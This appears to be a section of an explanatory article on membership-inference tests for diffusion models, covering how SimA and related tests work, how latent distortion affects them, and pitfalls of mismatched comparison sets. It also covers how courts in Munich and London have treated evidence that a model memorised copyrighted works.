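- SecMI takes a DDIM inversion step from a partly inverted picture, undoes the step and measures how far the result lies from where it started.
- PIA asks the network to predict the noise in the clean picture, adds that prediction as if it were real noise, and measures how much the next prediction differs from it.
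- SimA gives the network the picture without adding noise and measures the size of the noise it predicts, ‖ε(z, t)‖.

SimA relies on the fact that an ideal denoiser pulls its input toward an average of nearby training images, so it should pull a training image very little. In the earlier case where every training "image" is −1 or +1, with ᾱ = 0.9, the best possible network predicts noise of about 0.16 for the training value 1 and about −1.42 for 0.5, which is not in the training data. Because the predicted noise is smaller in magnitude for 1, SimA correctly rates it as more likely to be a training image.

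For the value 0, however, the prediction is exactly zero because the pulls from −1 and +1 cancel. SimA would therefore rank 0 as a more likely training value than either of the real ones. A photograph is unlikely to sit at such an exact balance point, but the example shows that something outside the training data can get a low score.

### Uneven memorization in the latent space

Tests of this kind work less well on models with a VAE than on those that work directly on pixels. Rao and colleagues argue that this is partly because the tests give every number in the compressed array equal weight. Changing some of those numbers can alter the decoded picture far more than changing others.

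They describe this with the matrix J, which records how fast each pixel value changes with each number in the array. From it they calculate

G = JᵀJ, distortion = √det(G)

The distortion is the factor by which the decoder expands a small region around the array. If the decoder stretched one direction by 2 and another by 3, the distortion would be 6. The full calculation is too slow for large arrays, so the method estimates the distortion from the 20 largest stretches.

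They then sorted pictures into four groups by distortion and ran SimA within each group. In every collection, the test separated members from held-out pictures better where distortion was higher, except at low noise levels on ImageNet, where the pattern reversed. The difference was large for CIFAR-10 and small for celebrity faces, whose distortion hardly varies. Members were compared only with held-out pictures from the same group, so the result doesn't simply reflect members having higher distortion. They conclude that diffusion models memorize pictures in high-distortion regions more strongly.

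Distortion tended to increase with the amount of fine detail in CIFAR-10 (a correlation of 0.72) and ImageNet (0.64), but to decrease with it in the faces (−0.29). Fine detail may therefore be part of what makes a picture easier to memorize.

The same matrix gives a score for each number in the array:

influence of number i = ‖∂x/∂z_i‖²

where x is the decoded picture. Rao and colleagues drop the 40% of numbers with the least influence and calculate the membership score from the rest. The influence scores come from the decoder, which isn't directly involved in training the diffusion network. These are the results for SimA:

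| Pictures | AUROC, all numbers | AUROC, 60% kept | Members found at 1% false positives, all numbers | Members found at 1% false positives, 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.913 | 19.9% | 24.6% |
| Celebrity faces | 0.847 | 0.882 | 11.1% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.726 | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Pokémon | 0.935 | 0.948 | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| MS-COCO | 0.937 | 0.969 | 29.8% | 49.4% |
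| Flickr | 0.700 | 0.736 | 2.6% | 3.5% |

Dropping the numbers improved all four tests on all six collections. Rao and colleagues put the average gain at 2.7 percentage points of AUROC and 6.4 points in the share of members found. Dropping 40% at random usually made SimA slightly worse, so it matters which numbers are dropped.

The last two columns matter more than the AUROC to someone who wants to make an accusation, and they vary far more. On Flickr photographs, a test with an AUROC of 0.736 finds only 3.5% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, so a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by only 3.5. If an auditor thought beforehand that an image had a 1 in 100 chance of being in the training set, a positive result would raise this to about 3% for Flickr and to 33% for MS-COCO. SecMI, the best of the improved tests on Flickr, still missed more than 93% of members.

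Conditions were also more favorable than in most real disputes. The last three rows come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 after further training on a small collection. For MS-COCO, the training ran for 100,000 steps on at most 2,500 pictures, so it used each one at least 40 times on average. Training on hundreds of millions of pictures repeats most of them far less often. The researchers also report the best result over a range of noise levels, and an auditor who had no images known to be in the training data couldn't tell which level was best.

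### Badly matched test sets

Rao and colleagues split each collection at random into members and held-out pictures, so the two groups should differ only in membership. This is rarely possible with a finished commercial model, because the developer has already trained on the whole collection. The non-members then have to come from another website or a later date, and they may be easier or harder to denoise for reasons unrelated to training.

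A modest difference of this kind is enough to produce impressive results. Suppose a test can't detect membership at all, but the non-members are busier pictures whose errors average one standard deviation higher. If both groups' errors are normally distributed, the test will have an AUROC of 0.76 and will find 9.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Those scores would be better than those of every test that Rao and colleagues ran on ImageNet and Flickr, where the groups were properly matched.

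The same thing happens with text. If the members are old articles and the non-members are new ones, a test can succeed by picking up on dates, names and events. An auditor can check whether a classifier can separate the two groups without using the model. A more direct check is to run the membership test on a second model trained on neither group. If the test still separates the groups, it is detecting something other than membership.

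### Testing a whole collection

A photographer or picture agency usually wants to know about thousands of pictures, and membership is much easier to detect across a large group than for a single picture. SimA's AUROC of 0.70 on Flickr before the improvement corresponds to a difference of 0.74 standard deviations between the average scores of members and non-members. That is too small to show whether one particular picture was in the training data. But with 100 pictures in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/100), or 0.14. The expected difference is then more than five standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

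Even a test with an AUROC of 0.52, which is practically useless for one picture, would show a difference of about five standard errors between two groups of 10,000 pictures each. This assumes that the scores are independent and that the developer used the whole collection. If the developer used only half of it, the expected difference is half as large.

Larger samples don't correct for a badly matched comparison, however. If the owner's pictures are 0.07 standard deviations easier to denoise than the comparison pictures, 10,000 of each will also give a difference of five standard errors, even if the model never saw any of the pictures. Larger collections therefore need more closely matched comparison pictures.

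An owner can arrange a good comparison in advance. A photographer who has two nearly identical frames of every scene could toss a coin to decide which one to publish and keep the other private. A consistent difference in a model's later response to the published and private frames would be hard to explain unless the model had trained on the published ones. The result would support a claim about the collection as a whole, but it wouldn't show which pictures the developer had used.

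### What courts have asked for

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of works it was trained on. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

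GEMA's evidence was that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the lyrics were in the model and that storing them as numerical weights was a form of copying. This is a reasonable inference by the standards of an audit, because a request for a named song's lyrics contains very little of the text. The rest must come from the model, unless the chatbot looks it up online.

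Getty didn't try to prove anything similar. It had dropped its claim about the training itself, having no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, whether or not it stored any photographs. The judge disagreed, holding that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not an infringing copy of them. The London ruling therefore gives little guidance on cases where a claimant shows that a model has memorized its pictures, even though Carlini and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion has memorized some images.

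The Munich court went further in July 2026, when it ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the case concerned six sample compositions, and that the court found infringement in the training, in the model itself, in offering the model to the public and in its output. The court held that a model copies a work if someone can recover the original from it, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect version.

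This doesn't seem to contradict the London ruling as directly as The Freelance believes, because the London case concerned a model that, on the facts before the court, didn't store the works.

Given a learned input vector, Llama 3.1 8B reproduces fan fiction published after its release, which it could not have contained. It would therefore be a problem if courts treated a model's output as proof of what the model contains without considering the input. The comparison with a JPEG fails in such cases because a JPEG file contains its whole picture, whereas here the vector holds most of the text. A court that hears evidence from inversion would need to ask how much of the work was already in the input, and whether the same search also recovers works that were not in the training data.

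Membership evidence bears on a different claim, that the developer copied works to train on them. Developers often concede this, in which case a membership test adds little. Such evidence could matter more when a developer won't disclose its training data.

Some copyright claims don't depend on what the model contains. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the European Union's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when responses from its chatbot, Gemini, infringe copyright. In such a case, a publisher could rely on the response itself, without showing where the text was stored.

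The law remains unsettled in both countries. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has taken its case to the Court of Appeal. Both Munich rulings are first-instance decisions, which higher German courts can overturn.
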